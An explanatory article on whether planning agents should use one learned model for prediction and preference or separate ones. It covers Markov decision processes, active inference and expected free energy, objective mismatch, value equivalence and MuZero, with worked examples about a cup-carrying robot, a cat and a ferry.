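# One learned world model for prediction and planning, or a separate model of preferences

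## The parts of a planning agent, and what "one model or two" can mean

In artificial intelligence, a planning agent is a system that chooses actions by predicting what each would lead to and comparing the results. Chess programs work this way, as do robots that compute a route before moving. Such an agent needs a way to predict what will happen and a way to judge which outcomes are worth bringing about. Programmers once wrote both by hand, but machine learning can now supply either one. Designers can therefore put both in one learned model, use two models that share some parts, or keep the two separate. This choice affects how the agent behaves when its predictions are poor, how easily its owners can give it a new goal, and whether anyone can tell a false prediction from an unwelcome preference.

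A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen if the agent takes given actions in the current situation. An evaluator scores the predicted outcomes as better or worse. It may be a hand-written utility function or a reward model, which is a network trained on human judgements. The planner searches over actions, using the world model's predictions and the evaluator's scores. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation. An agent with a good enough policy can act without looking ahead, and many systems use a planner mainly to train a policy.

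### The formal setting

The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process, which Murphy (2025) lays out in full in *Reinforcement Learning*. At each step t, the environment is in a state sₜ, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment moves to the next state with transition probability p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). "Markov" means this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward function R(s, a) scores each single step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards.

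A plan is a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ, and its expected return is

J(a₀, …, aₙ) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … + γⁿR(sₙ, aₙ) ]

Here E is the average over all the state sequences the plan could produce, weighted by their probability under p. The planner looks for the plan with the highest J. If the agent follows a policy from state s instead of a fixed plan, the same kind of average gives the value of s under that policy. A value function estimates this value for every state.

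The discount factor γ matters because it determines how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and for 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. The effective horizon, the number of steps ahead that count for the planner, is 1/(1−γ), so at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. In one of Murphy's examples, γ is 0.95 and each step lasts a tenth of a second, which gives a horizon of 20 steps, or two seconds.

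A real agent rarely has the true p, so it uses a learned substitute, the world model, and often a learned substitute for R as well. To score a plan, it makes a rollout, a sequence of steps each predicted from the one before, and adds up the predicted rewards. The planner therefore maximises an estimate of J that includes errors in both the predicted steps and the predicted rewards.

The agent also usually doesn't see the whole state. For example, a camera shows only one side of the table. The world model then keeps a latent state, an internal summary of the situation built from past observations and actions, and predicts how this summary will change instead of predicting raw images. A well-known 2018 design by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber compressed each video frame of 64 × 64 pixels into 32 numbers, according to the survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *World Models*.

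Where the reward belongs in this picture is less clear than the formula suggests. Murphy describes two arrangements. In one, the environment sends out a reward along with the next state, and a world model can predict it like any other sensor reading. In the other, the agent computes the reward itself by comparing its state with a goal. Researchers also differ on whether a world model includes the reward. Murphy counts the distribution of rewards as part of the world model, while Zidan and colleagues treat a reward predictor as a standard but optional component. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excludes the reward, the discount factor and the planner from the world model, and treats them as users of its output. So two researchers can both say that an agent "has a world model" and disagree about whether that model includes the reward. The confusion goes away if "world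 model" means only the prediction of what happens and "evaluator" means whatever does the scoring, even when one network does both.

### A cup and two paths

A robot has to carry a full cup across a room. On the short path, it spills the cup with probability 0.2. On the long path, which goes around the furniture, it spills with probability 0.05. Safe arrival is worth 10 and a spill −20, and the extra time on the long path subtracts 2. The robot makes only one decision, so discounting doesn't matter.

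Short path: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

Long path: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) − 2 = 6.5

The robot takes the long path. The world model supplied the two spill chances, and the evaluator supplied the 10, the −20 and the 2.

Now suppose that the owner is in a hurry and raises the time cost from 2 to 6. The long path falls to 2.5, the short path stays at 4, and the robot takes the short one. It has learned nothing new about the room. Its world model still gives one spill in five trips, and under the new scores that is a price worth paying. (The choice flips once the time cost passes 4.5.)

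Now the time cost is 2 again, but the prediction is wrong. The robot believes that the short path, like the long one, spills only 0.05 of the time. The short path then scores 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5 against the long path's 6.5, so the robot takes it. It still gets only 4 on average, 2.5 less than the long path would have brought. A smaller error could also change the choice, since the short path scores higher whenever the believed spill chance is below about 0.117.

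In both cases the robot takes the short path and spills about one time in five, but the two errors need different repairs. A log of a hundred trips with some twenty spills is strong evidence against the predicted spill probability of 0.05. No log of trips can show that a time penalty of 6 is wrong, because that number is meant to represent the owner's preferences, and only the owner can say whether it does. Someone inspecting the agent can tell the two errors apart only if it stores its predictions and preferences separately in a readable form. A policy that contains only "take the short path" doesn't show which one is wrong. A stored value of 8.5 for the path is hardly more useful, since it could result from an overly optimistic forecast or from a high value placed on safe arrival.

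This is the clearest argument for keeping predictions and preferences separate. How separate they are in a given design depends on what "separate" means.

### Four questions in one phrase

"One model or two" can refer to at least four different questions, and a designer can combine the answers fairly freely.

A model's probabilities can also encode preferences. In the cup example, the 0.2 stands for a frequency. A designer could instead raise the probabilities of the outcomes the robot should reach, so that the model rates dry floors as more probable than they are, and let the robot act to make those predictions come true. Some of the probabilities in such a model, called a biased generative model, no longer represent how often the cup spills. Biased generative models are central to active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats perception and action as two ways of making predictions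 and the world match.

Designers can train the model to match what happens next as closely as possible, or to produce good plans, whatever else it leaves out. Zidan and colleagues cite Ha and Schmidhuber's warning that a visual model trained without a task may reproduce unimportant detail and miss the features that success depends on. The cup robot's model, for example, might reproduce the carpet's pattern perfectly and omit the loose tile. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, is instead trained to predict reward, value and policy, and never reconstructs the board or the screen. Nobody has biased its probabilities toward good outcomes, but what it represents and ignores depends on the reward used in training, so preferences have still shaped the model.

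The world model and the evaluator can share weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or a latent state. In a common arrangement, one network turns the camera image into a latent state, a second part predicts the next latent state, and a small add-on reads the latent state and outputs a reward. Sharing means the evaluator doesn't have to learn to process images from scratch. But if the designers retrain the part that produces the latent state, the evaluator receives inputs whose meaning may have shifted. Sharing doesn't determine whether the probabilities are factual, since a single network can share nearly everything between the two and still output an unbiased probability of 0.2 for the spill and, separately, a reward of −20.

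A predictor can be used without a planner. Chu and colleagues give the example of a weather emulator, which can simulate many steps ahead but leaves people to read the forecast and decide what to do. In the cup example, such a program would report 0.2 for one path and 0.05 for the other without choosing between them. Scientist AI, a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, uses this arrangement as a safety measure by keeping goals outside the predictor.

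Four positions in the debate come apart on these questions.

| Position | Preferences in the probabilities? | Model trained for | Shared weights or latent state? | Does anything plan with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active inference | Yes | Prediction, with preferred outcomes built in | Yes, one generative model | Yes |
| Model for planning only (MuZero) | No | Planning | Yes | Yes |
| Factual world model with a separate evaluator | No | Prediction | Separate weights; the evaluator may read the latent state | Yes |
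| Predictor that does not plan (Scientist AI) | No | Prediction | No | Not inside the predictor; an outside system may |

Working systems fit the rows less neatly. Dreamer is a family of agents that learn behaviour by practising inside their own world model. On the first two questions it belongs in the third row, because its model learns to predict and its probabilities are not tilted. But its reward predictor and the value function that guides its behaviour both work from the world model's latent state. Dreamer therefore counts as two models if the test is how the probabilities are treated, but as one if the test is only whether parts are shared.

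### Where the parts came from

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed the idea of an internal model during the Second World War, before computer scientists took it up. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) wrote that an organism that carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives and "conclude which is the best of them" before it acts. His standard example was an engineer who designs a bridge in the mind and knows that it will bear a train, instead of building bridges and waiting to see which ones fall. Craik discussed at length how one process can imitate another, but he said much less about what makes an alternative the best one, apart from some remarks on survival. His account therefore includes an evaluator but not much theory of how it works.

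Early AI programs used hand-written world models, which did not scale to realistic settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on internal models; Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* quotes his slogan that "the world is its own best model". Learned models appeared around the same time. In 1990 Schmidhuber, in *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, described an agent made of two neural networks, a controller that acts and a model that predicts the controller's next inputs. Some of those inputs represent "pain" and "pleasure", and each has a fixed desired level. The model predicts these inputs along with the others, but their desired levels are constants set outside the model. The controller learns from the gap between the actual and desired levels. It uses the model to estimate how a change in its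 own weights would have altered the actual levels, so errors in the model distort what the controller learns. Schmidhuber also noted that a controller may repeat one action indefinitely because a poor model predicts good results from it, and the model then never receives the data about other actions that would correct it. In his group's trials at balancing a pole on a cart without speed readings, the best results came when the researchers replaced the learned model with exact equations.

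Richard Sutton's Dyna, from the same year, is closer to the modern division of labour. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes a basic version with a policy, an evaluation function and a world model, each updated by a separate learning process. The world model returns both the next state and the reward, so the agent can learn from imagined steps just as it does from real ones. Sutton tested this in a maze on a 6 by 9 grid. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, the agent was generally following the optimal path by its fourth trip, far sooner than an agent that learned from real steps alone. In a second maze, the short route closed after 1,000 steps and a longer one opened. The basic version received almost no reward from then on. Two variants, which stored a value for each pair of state and action instead of having a separate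 policy and evaluation function, reliably found the new route after about 800 steps. The change in the maze had made the world model wrong in all three versions, which differed in their other components.

Today's best-known world models are large neural networks trained on video and other recordings, mostly without labels, to predict how a scene will change, often in response to an action. Zidan and colleagues name Meta's V-JEPA 2, which is used for robot planning; Google DeepMind's Genie, which generates virtual worlds that a user can act in; and NVIDIA's Cosmos, a simulator for robots and other physical machines.

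## Preferences written into the predictive model: active inference

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, and his colleagues developed active inference as a theory of how animals perceive and act. It starts from homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps quantities such as blood sugar within a preferred range. Gottwald and Braun (2020) explain in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* that the theory expresses this preferred range as a probability distribution that gives the desired sensations a high probability. An animal that senses something improbable can then either revise its beliefs or act.

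The agent uses a generative model, a probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world change and produce observations. Friston and colleagues also write the agent's preferences into this model, which makes it a biased generative model.

Proponents of active inference argue that writing preferences into the predictive model requires fewer separate parts. A conventional planning agent needs a world model, a separately written or trained evaluator, and usually an added mechanism to make it explore. In active inference, perception, learning and action all reduce one kind of quantity, free energy, and exploration follows from reducing it. In *Active inference* (2019), Sajid, Ball and colleagues, including Friston, add that reward becomes just another observation the agent may prefer. Whether warmth is good then depends on the agent rather than its surroundings, and can differ between agents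 or change over time.

### Variational free energy

The surprise of an observation o is −ln P(o), so a certain observation has a surprise of 0 and a rare one has a large surprise. To compute P(o), the agent would have to add up every hidden state that could have produced o, and there are usually far too many. Instead it keeps an approximate belief Q(s) about the hidden state s and computes the variational free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise:

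F = D[ Q(s) ‖ P(s) ] − E[ ln P(o | s) ]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0 when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Here it measures how far the agent's new belief Q is from its earlier belief P(s). The other term, an average over Q, measures how well the new belief accounts for the observation. A belief with a low F accounts for what the agent senses without departing from the earlier belief more than necessary.

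Suppose a cat is outside a closed room with a stove in it. The stove is lit on half of all days. A lit stove crackles nine times in ten, and when it's unlit the pipes make the same noise two times in ten. The cat hears crackling. If it still believes the stove is lit with probability 0.5, its free energy is 0.86. If it raises that probability to 0.82, the answer from Bayes' rule, its free energy falls to 0.60, which is the minimum and equals the surprise of the noise.

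Learning also reduces free energy, but more slowly. If the pipes are noisier than the cat's model predicts, raising the 0.2 lowers free energy on average over many days.

### Expected free energy

A plan concerns observations that the agent has not made yet, so it needs a different formula. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, write the expected free energy of a plan π as

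G(π) = − E[ ln P̃(o) ] − E[ D[ Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π) ] ]

A plan here is a fixed sequence of actions, which the active inference literature calls a "policy". P̃(o) is the distribution of preferred observations, and both averages are taken over the observations the agent predicts if it follows plan π. The average of ln P̃(o) is high when the plan is likely to lead to preferred observations. The other average is the expected information gain, which is how far the agent expects an observation to shift its belief about the hidden state. The agent favours plans with a low G.

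The cat's preferences assign probability 0.9 to warmth and 0.1 to cold. An oven in the kitchen goes on and off at random, and the cat predicts warmth there with probability 0.7. The stove room is always warm if the stove is lit and always cold if it isn't. The cat hasn't been near the stove room's door today, so it predicts warmth in that room with probability 0.5.

Kitchen: 0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.76

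Stove room: 0.5 × ln 0.9 + 0.5 × ln 0.1 ≈ −1.20

The cat should go to the kitchen if only its preferences count. But it would learn nothing there, because its model treats the oven as noise. If it looks into the stove room, it learns which of two equally likely possibilities is true, an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

| Option | Preference term | Information gain | Expected free energy |
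|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | −0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Stove room, stove unknown | −1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Stove room, known to be lit | −0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Stove room, known to be unlit | −2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |

So the cat looks into the stove room first. It then knows where to spend the day and is no longer curious about the stove. Sajid and colleagues contrast this with usual reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards and designers make them explore by adding random actions or a bonus for novelty.

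A planner that maximises reward can also choose to look, if it takes into account what it will know later. For this cat, looking loses 0.44 in preference on the first visit and gains an average of 0.33 on each later one, so it yields a net gain if at least two more visits follow. The active inference cat looks even on its last visit of the day, when it can't use the answer. Sajid and colleagues accept that information has value for their agents whether or not it leads to reward, and that the resulting behaviour may not maximise reward.

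They also see an advantage in not having to set a weight between curiosity and reward, though they grant that the precision of the agent's prior beliefs plays a similar role. For example, if the cat prefers warmth with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, the kitchen scores 1.39 and the stove room 1.61, so the cat no longer looks. The choice of hidden states also matters. If the model had included the oven as a hidden state, going to the kitchen would have brought an information gain of 0.61, and the kitchen would have won easily.

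### An experiment on a frozen lake

Sajid and colleagues tested the idea on a nine-square version of FrozenLake, a standard exercise in which an agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a frisbee without falling into a hole. Reaching the frisbee scored 100. With the frisbee and the hole in fixed places, the active inference agent averaged 99.9, and a reinforcement learning agent with a probabilistic world model averaged 99.8.

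The researchers then swapped the frisbee and the hole at five points during 500 episodes. The active inference agent still averaged 98.9, while the other model-based agent's average fell to 64.4. The active inference agent recovered within one episode of a swap, whereas the reinforcement learning agents needed about 40 episodes to recover from the first swap.

The gap of 34 points is weak evidence about whether preferences belong in the predictive model, because the two agents had different world models. The active inference agent's model had a variable for which of the two layouts was in force, so it only had to notice a switch. The other agent had to see enough of the new layout to outweigh all its evidence for the old one. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a reinforcement learning agent might do as well with more design work. In the fixed lake, when they translated rewards into matching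 preferences, the two agents behaved almost identically.

### The dark room

Critics of Friston's theory have long objected that an agent that wants to avoid surprise would seem to do best in a dark, silent room where nothing happens, yet animals don't live like that.

Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on the model. A creature whose model leads it to expect food, light and company will find a dark room very surprising and will leave. Only a creature suited to dark rooms would stay. In the cat example, a room known to be cold has the highest expected free energy in the table, even though it is predictable.

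The reply works only if ordinary learning doesn't change the expectation of food and warmth. A cat shut in a cold room for months should learn to predict cold. If that learning also changed P̃, the cat would stop wanting to leave. Sajid and colleagues let some agents learn their preferences from the outcomes they reached, and they note that such an agent can settle into a niche where it receives as little reward as possible.

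Curiosity can guide an agent without preferences only for a time. In the same experiments, such an agent fell into the hole about as often as it reached the frisbee, since either one revealed the layout. If the lake never changes, the agent eventually has nothing left to find out, and Sajid and colleagues expect its behaviour to lose its purpose. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) argue more generally in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that minimising free energy does not by itself produce goals. Somebody has to specify the preference distribution, which they regard as effectively the same job as designing a reward function.

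### Tilting the model or adding a variable

Researchers in machine learning have another way to turn planning into a problem of probability. In control as inference, the designer leaves the predictive model as it is and adds an "optimality" variable, which is 1 or 0 at each step. Its probability depends on the reward r:

p(optimality = 1 | s, a) = exp( r(s, a) )

(Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability.) The agent assumes that every step is optimal and infers which actions it most probably took.

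Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, put the two methods into common notation and found that they differ mainly in where they encode value. Control as inference encodes it in a separate optimality variable and keeps the model of observations factual. Active inference has no such variable. It tilts the model's own distribution over observations toward preferred ones, so that the model, in their words, "preferentially predicts our preferences being fulfilled". They conclude that active inference loses a degree of freedom. With an optimality variable, the cat's designer can separately set how often a room is cold and how bad cold is. In a tilted model, a low probability of cold could mean either that cold is rare or that it is unwelcome.

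The choice also affects exploration. Millidge and colleagues derive the information gain from the active inference version, while control as inference explores only randomly, by keeping the agent's actions varied. Control as inference also makes an agent risk-seeking if the agent may infer changes in the dynamics as well as in its actions.

### One distribution or two

The complaint about the lost degree of freedom fits the idea of a biased model better than it fits the formula for expected free energy. For warmth in the kitchen, the cat used two numbers, a prediction of 0.7 and a preference of 0.9. Sajid and colleagues also give the formula in a form that makes this plain:

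G(π) = D[ Q(o | π) ‖ P̃(o) ] + E[ H[ P(o | s) ] ]

The divergence compares predicted observations with preferred ones. The entropy, H, measures how uncertain the observation remains once the state is known. The kitchen scores 0.15 + 0.61 and the stove room 0.51 + 0, the same totals as before. If the agent used a single distribution for both predictions and preferences, the divergence would always be 0.

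The agent on the frozen lake shows how much preferences can differ from predictions. At the start, it considered the two layouts equally likely, but its preferences made the good outcome e⁸ (about 3,000) times as probable as the bad one, which would be absurd as a forecast.

In the typical program that Torresan and colleagues describe, the agent learns one table for how states produce observations and another for how actions change states. The preference distribution is fixed in advance, and the agent uses it only to calculate how likely it is to follow each plan. However much the cat likes warmth, its prediction for the kitchen stays at 0.7. Its liking for warmth changes only what it expects itself to do, which is to choose plans that lead to warmth. The tables are the world model and the preference distribution is the evaluator, and a programmer can replace the evaluator without changing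 the tables.

Gottwald and Braun find a similar split between perception and action, which are claimed to minimise one quantity. They identify two ways of combining the predictions with the desired distribution, neither of which follows from first principles. The more popular way builds expected free energy into the probabilities of actions. Expected free energy depends on the agent's current beliefs, so the target changes as the agent fits its beliefs to it. In practice researchers ignore this dependence, and Gottwald and Braun conclude that perception and action effectively minimise two different free energies.

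The other way is to multiply the desired distribution into the predictions. This mixes preferences with predictions, although Gottwald and Braun show that the result is a special case of control as inference, so the same agent could be written with a separate variable for success. Whether the two can be inspected separately then depends on what the program stores. Anyone can inspect the factors 0.7 and 0.9 if the program stores both, but nobody can recover the 0.7 if it stores only their product, 0.63.

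So the most widely used version unifies preferences and prediction mostly in notation. The claim that curiosity arises automatically needs a similar qualification. Sajid and colleagues concede that their basic argument doesn't settle the form of expected free energy, and they set aside an alternative because its agents don't seek information. In *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, Millidge (2021) divides the possible objectives into "evidence" and "divergence" objectives and attributes differences in exploration to that choice. A designer who picks expected free energy doesn't have to add a curiosity bonus, because the formula already contains one.

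### Exchanging beliefs for preferences

There is a deeper reason why the two are so easy to write as one. Expected value is a sum of products, probability times utility, and a factor can move from one side of a product to the other. Rosas and colleagues call this "object duality". In one version, each outcome with probability p and utility u gets the new values

p′ = g(u)p / Σ g(u)p and u′ = u / g(u)

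where g(u) = 1 + βu, the sum runs over all outcomes, and β is any number that keeps g positive. The ranking of plans stays the same.

Suppose warmth is worth 1 to the cat, cold is worth 0, and β = 1. The original cat gives warmth a probability of 0.7 in the kitchen and 0.5 in the stove room. The transformed cat gives it probabilities of 0.82 and 0.67 but values it at only 0.5. The expected values of the two rooms are 0.7 and 0.5 for the original cat and 0.41 and 0.33 for the transformed cat. Both cats therefore go to the kitchen, and nobody could tell them apart by watching their choices.

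Thermometer readings from the kitchen could be used to distinguish the two cats, since they would show warmth seven times in ten and only the original cat predicts that frequency correctly. The duality limits what an observer can learn from choices alone, but the original cat is still the better forecaster, and the duality gives a designer no reason to prefer the mixed description.

Rosas and colleagues also show how to turn any total reward J into a preference distribution, by making the probability of each course of events h proportional to exp(βJ(h)). Minimising the preference part of expected free energy is then the same as maximising expected reward. But minimising the full expected free energy doesn't always lead to the same behaviour, partly because standard active inference scores fixed sequences of actions without accounting for the agent's chance to react along the way. They cite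 a 2023 proof by Lancelot Da Costa and others that, when the dynamics are known and preferences are extremely sharp, the standard method matches the best reward-maximising behaviour one step ahead, but not in general beyond that. A recursive version called sophisticated inference restores the match over any finite number of steps.

### Soft and hard preferences

The number β sets how sharp the preferences are. Torresan and colleagues tested the effect of sharpness on agents that had to cross a grid of nine tiles from one corner to the opposite one, without knowing at first where each action led. Agents with hard preferences put nearly all the probability on a single tile, while those with soft preferences spread it according to distance from the goal. Half of each kind also had "goal shaping", a separate preferred tile or spread of tiles for every time step. They trained ten agents of each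 of the four resulting kinds for 200 episodes.

With hard preferences and goal shaping, every agent reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft preferences and shaping took longer and occasionally failed. Without shaping, the success rate collapsed around episode 50, then recovered to at least 60% in most episodes. But these agents learned more about the grid, and between them they found all six routes to the goal.

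The failures come from how expected free energy scores plans whose outcomes the agent can't predict. Torresan and colleagues found that plans that never reach the goal could score better than plans that do, because the agents had rarely tried the failing plans and didn't know where they led. A prediction spread over many tiles diverges less from a sharp preference than a confident prediction of the wrong tile does. Suppose the goal has a preferred probability of 0.96 and each of the other eight tiles 0.005. A step that certainly lands on a wrong tile then has a divergence of 5.3 from the preference, and a step that could equally land on any tile has 2.5. A familiar four-step route to the goal passes through three wrong tiles and totals 15.9. A four-step plan about which the agent knows nothing totals 10.1, which is the better score because lower divergence is preferred.

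Goal shaping with hard preferences removes the problem, because each tile on the route is then the preferred one at the step when the agent should be there. Soft preferences reduce it. The agents also weigh plans by a variational free energy that penalises unfamiliar ones, and they choose the action with the most support across all plans, so a single bad plan often does no harm even if it ranks highest. When an agent does follow an unfamiliar plan, it learns where the plan leads and scores it correctly afterwards. On a grid of nine tiles, this takes one failed episode.

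## A world model trained only for what planning needs

Preferences can also determine what a world model represents, without being built into its probabilities. A network has too few weights to store all the detail in the world, so some researchers conclude that it needs to be accurate only where an error would change a decision. MuZero is the best-known agent built on this view.

### Objective mismatch

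Most learned world models maximise likelihood, the probability that the model gives to what actually happened next. From recorded steps, each with a state s, an action a and the next state s′, training finds the weights θ that maximise

Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a)

The world model is trained to maximise the likelihood of observed data, while the planner maximises predicted reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the gap between these goals in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. The model's training objective does not include reward, so it penalises an error that ruins a plan no more than an equally improbable error that harms nothing.

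Suppose a robot has to catch a ball in front of a hedge. Its world model is trained to minimise the total squared error of the predicted camera frames, a common form of likelihood training. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, and in each frame the ball covers 4 pixels and the leaves cover 3,000. One model predicts the leaves with an average squared error of 0.01 per pixel but omits the ball, which adds an error of 1 for each of the ball's pixels, for a total of 34. Another model predicts the ball perfectly and the leaves with an average squared error of 0.02 per pixel, for a total of 60. Training selects the model that omits the ball. A larger network might predict both well, and then the mismatch between the training objective and the robot's task would do no harm.

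There is a respectable case for likelihood all the same. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to a result called the simulation lemma. Let ε be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the predicted distribution of next states, measured on the data that the agent collected. If the agent keeps to the policy that collected the data, its predicted return is wrong by at most

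√2 γ R √ε / (1−γ)²

where R is the largest possible reward for one step. Another term is added if the policy changes. As ε shrinks to 0, so does the first term, whatever the rewards are, which is why an accurate model looks like a safe thing to aim for.

The guarantee is weak unless the model is nearly perfect. With γ = 0.95, the total return can't exceed 20R, and guaranteeing an error of at most R would require ε to be below about 0.0000035. Wei and colleagues add that in a complex environment ε may never reach 0, even with unlimited data, if the network is too small or has the wrong form. They also say that, in theory, an agent that tracked its full uncertainty about the dynamics could learn from single steps without losing anything, but the computation is generally intractable.

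### How well likelihood tracks reward

Lambert and colleagues tested the link between likelihood and reward on two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure called the half-cheetah run. They collected 1,000 cart-pole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models, all from PETS, an algorithm that plans with a neural network that outputs probabilities. For each model, they measured the likelihood it assigned to recorded data and the planner's average reward over ten trials with that model.

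Models that assigned higher likelihood to recordings of expert runs tended to bring more reward. The trend broke down as the recordings covered more of the possible states, and it was no longer clear on samples from the whole range. This fits the view that a model's accuracy matters mainly in the states that good plans reach. It also means that likelihood is a fair guide when measured on those states.

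When the researchers trained cart-pole models on data from the whole range, the reward was also highest at a very different point in training than prediction error was lowest. Prediction error was still falling slowly after 500 passes through the data.

They then deliberately tried to break a cart-pole model that achieved a reward of 176, where the maximum is about 180. They changed only its last layer, which holds about 1% of the weights, using an automatic search for changes that lowered the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. So a high likelihood doesn't guarantee good control. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the researchers were searching for one.

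As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues proposed giving each training example a weight that shrinks with its distance from an expert's path. This helped on small datasets. But the planner did worse with a model trained only on points very close to the path, because the planner sometimes strayed and the model had no data about the surroundings. The method also needs the expert's path in advance, which they admit makes it impractical. Weighting by reward would avoid that requirement, but they expected it to produce a model that is accurate near the goal and less accurate along the route there.

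### Matching values instead of states

Amir-massoud Farahmand had already proposed a more direct approach, which puts the value function into the model's training loss. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, with Farahmand among them, give his 2018 version. For one step it is

loss = ( E_model[ V(s′) ] − E_world[ V(s′) ] )²

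V is the agent's current value function. The loss depends only on the difference between the next state's average value in the model and its average value in the world.

Suppose a courier crosses a river on a ferry that lands at the east pier or the west pier with equal probability. The rest of the trip is worth 8 from the east pier and 4 from the west pier. The trip is short enough to ignore discounting, so the crossing is worth 6 on average. One world model gives the east and west piers a probability of 0.5 each. Another predicts that the ferry always lands at a disused middle pier, from which the rest of the trip would be worth 6.

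The second model has the worst possible likelihood, because no ferry ever lands at the middle pier. Both models have a loss of 0 under Farahmand's measure, while a model that always predicts the east pier has a loss of (8 − 6)² = 4. If the courier could cross by a bridge instead, for a trip worth 5, both models with zero loss would lead to the right choice, the ferry.

Christopher Grimm and colleagues turned this idea into a definition in 2020. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, restate it with the Bellman update, the standard step for computing values. For a policy π and any function v that assigns numbers to states, the update is

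T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

where the average covers the actions that π may choose and the states that may follow. A model is value-equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if it gives the same update as the real environment, in every state, for every policy and function in the two sets. The middle-pier model passes for the courier's present values. If the trip from the west pier became worth 2, the true average would fall to 5 while the model still gave 6.

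Adding policies and functions to the sets therefore rules out models. Once the sets contain every policy and every function, only a perfect model remains. Grimm and colleagues avoided this in 2021 with a looser requirement, proper value equivalence, which a model meets if each policy in the set has the same value function in the model as in the world. Many models can meet it even when the set contains every policy. A part of the state that affects no policy's value, such as the hedge behind the ball, can behave in any way in the model.

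They also proved that if such a model gives the right values for every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state), then the best policy in the model is also the best in the world. Leaving out even one deterministic policy can break this guarantee, because that policy may be the only optimal one and the model may give it too low a value. An agent that learns from experience has tried only a small fraction of these policies.

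### How MuZero plans

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, searched ahead in Go, chess and shogi using the true rules of each game. MuZero learns its own substitute for the rules. It matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in those games and was the strongest system of its time on Atari video games. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe its three learned functions:

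z₀ = h(s)

(zₖ₊₁, uₖ) = g(zₖ, aₖ)

(πₖ, vₖ) = f(zₖ)

The function h turns the present situation into a latent state z₀. The function g takes a latent state and an action and computes the next latent state and a predicted reward u. The function f takes any latent state and computes a value v and a policy prior π, which gives each action a probability before any search.

Before each move, the agent builds a tree of possible futures by Monte Carlo tree search. Every simulation starts at the present latent state and follows, at each point, the action with the highest

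Q(a) + c π(a) √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value that earlier simulations found for the action, N(a) is how often they tried it, N is the total number of tries at that point, and c is about 1.25. When a simulation leaves the known part of the tree, g computes a new latent state, f estimates its value, and the program updates the averages along the path. After the search, the agent picks a real move, and is more likely to pick moves that were tried more often.

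The policy prior strongly influences this search. Suppose that after 16 simulations the search has tried move A 12 times, with an average value of 0.5, and move B 4 times, with an average of 0.6. With a prior of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, A scores 0.85 and B scores 0.70, so the next simulation tries A again, despite its lower average. With equal priors, A would score 0.69 and B 1.10, so the next simulation would try B.

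For training, the program takes a stretch of real play and encodes only its first state. It then applies g several times in a row, using the actions the agent took. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted value with the sum of the next few real rewards plus the search's estimate of what comes after them, and the policy prior with the proportion of tries the search gave each move. It adjusts h, g and f together to reduce all three errors.

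Training never compares the model's predictions with the next screen or board position. It also doesn't require the latent state that g computes to resemble the one h produces when the next observation arrives. He et al. cite an earlier study that found large differences between MuZero's learned dynamics and the real transitions.

Grimm and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error in their notion of proper value equivalence, so training that reduces the loss also limits the error. A change to MuZero based on this result brought a small but significant improvement on Atari.

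### Policies that MuZero has not tried

He and colleagues tested whether training produces a value-equivalent model, which an upper bound doesn't show. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of the game Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Then they compared the total reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the sequence earned.

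The models were very accurate a step or two ahead, but their errors grew with every further step, even for the agent's own policy, which had produced the training data. So the models didn't meet the definition of value equivalence even for that policy.

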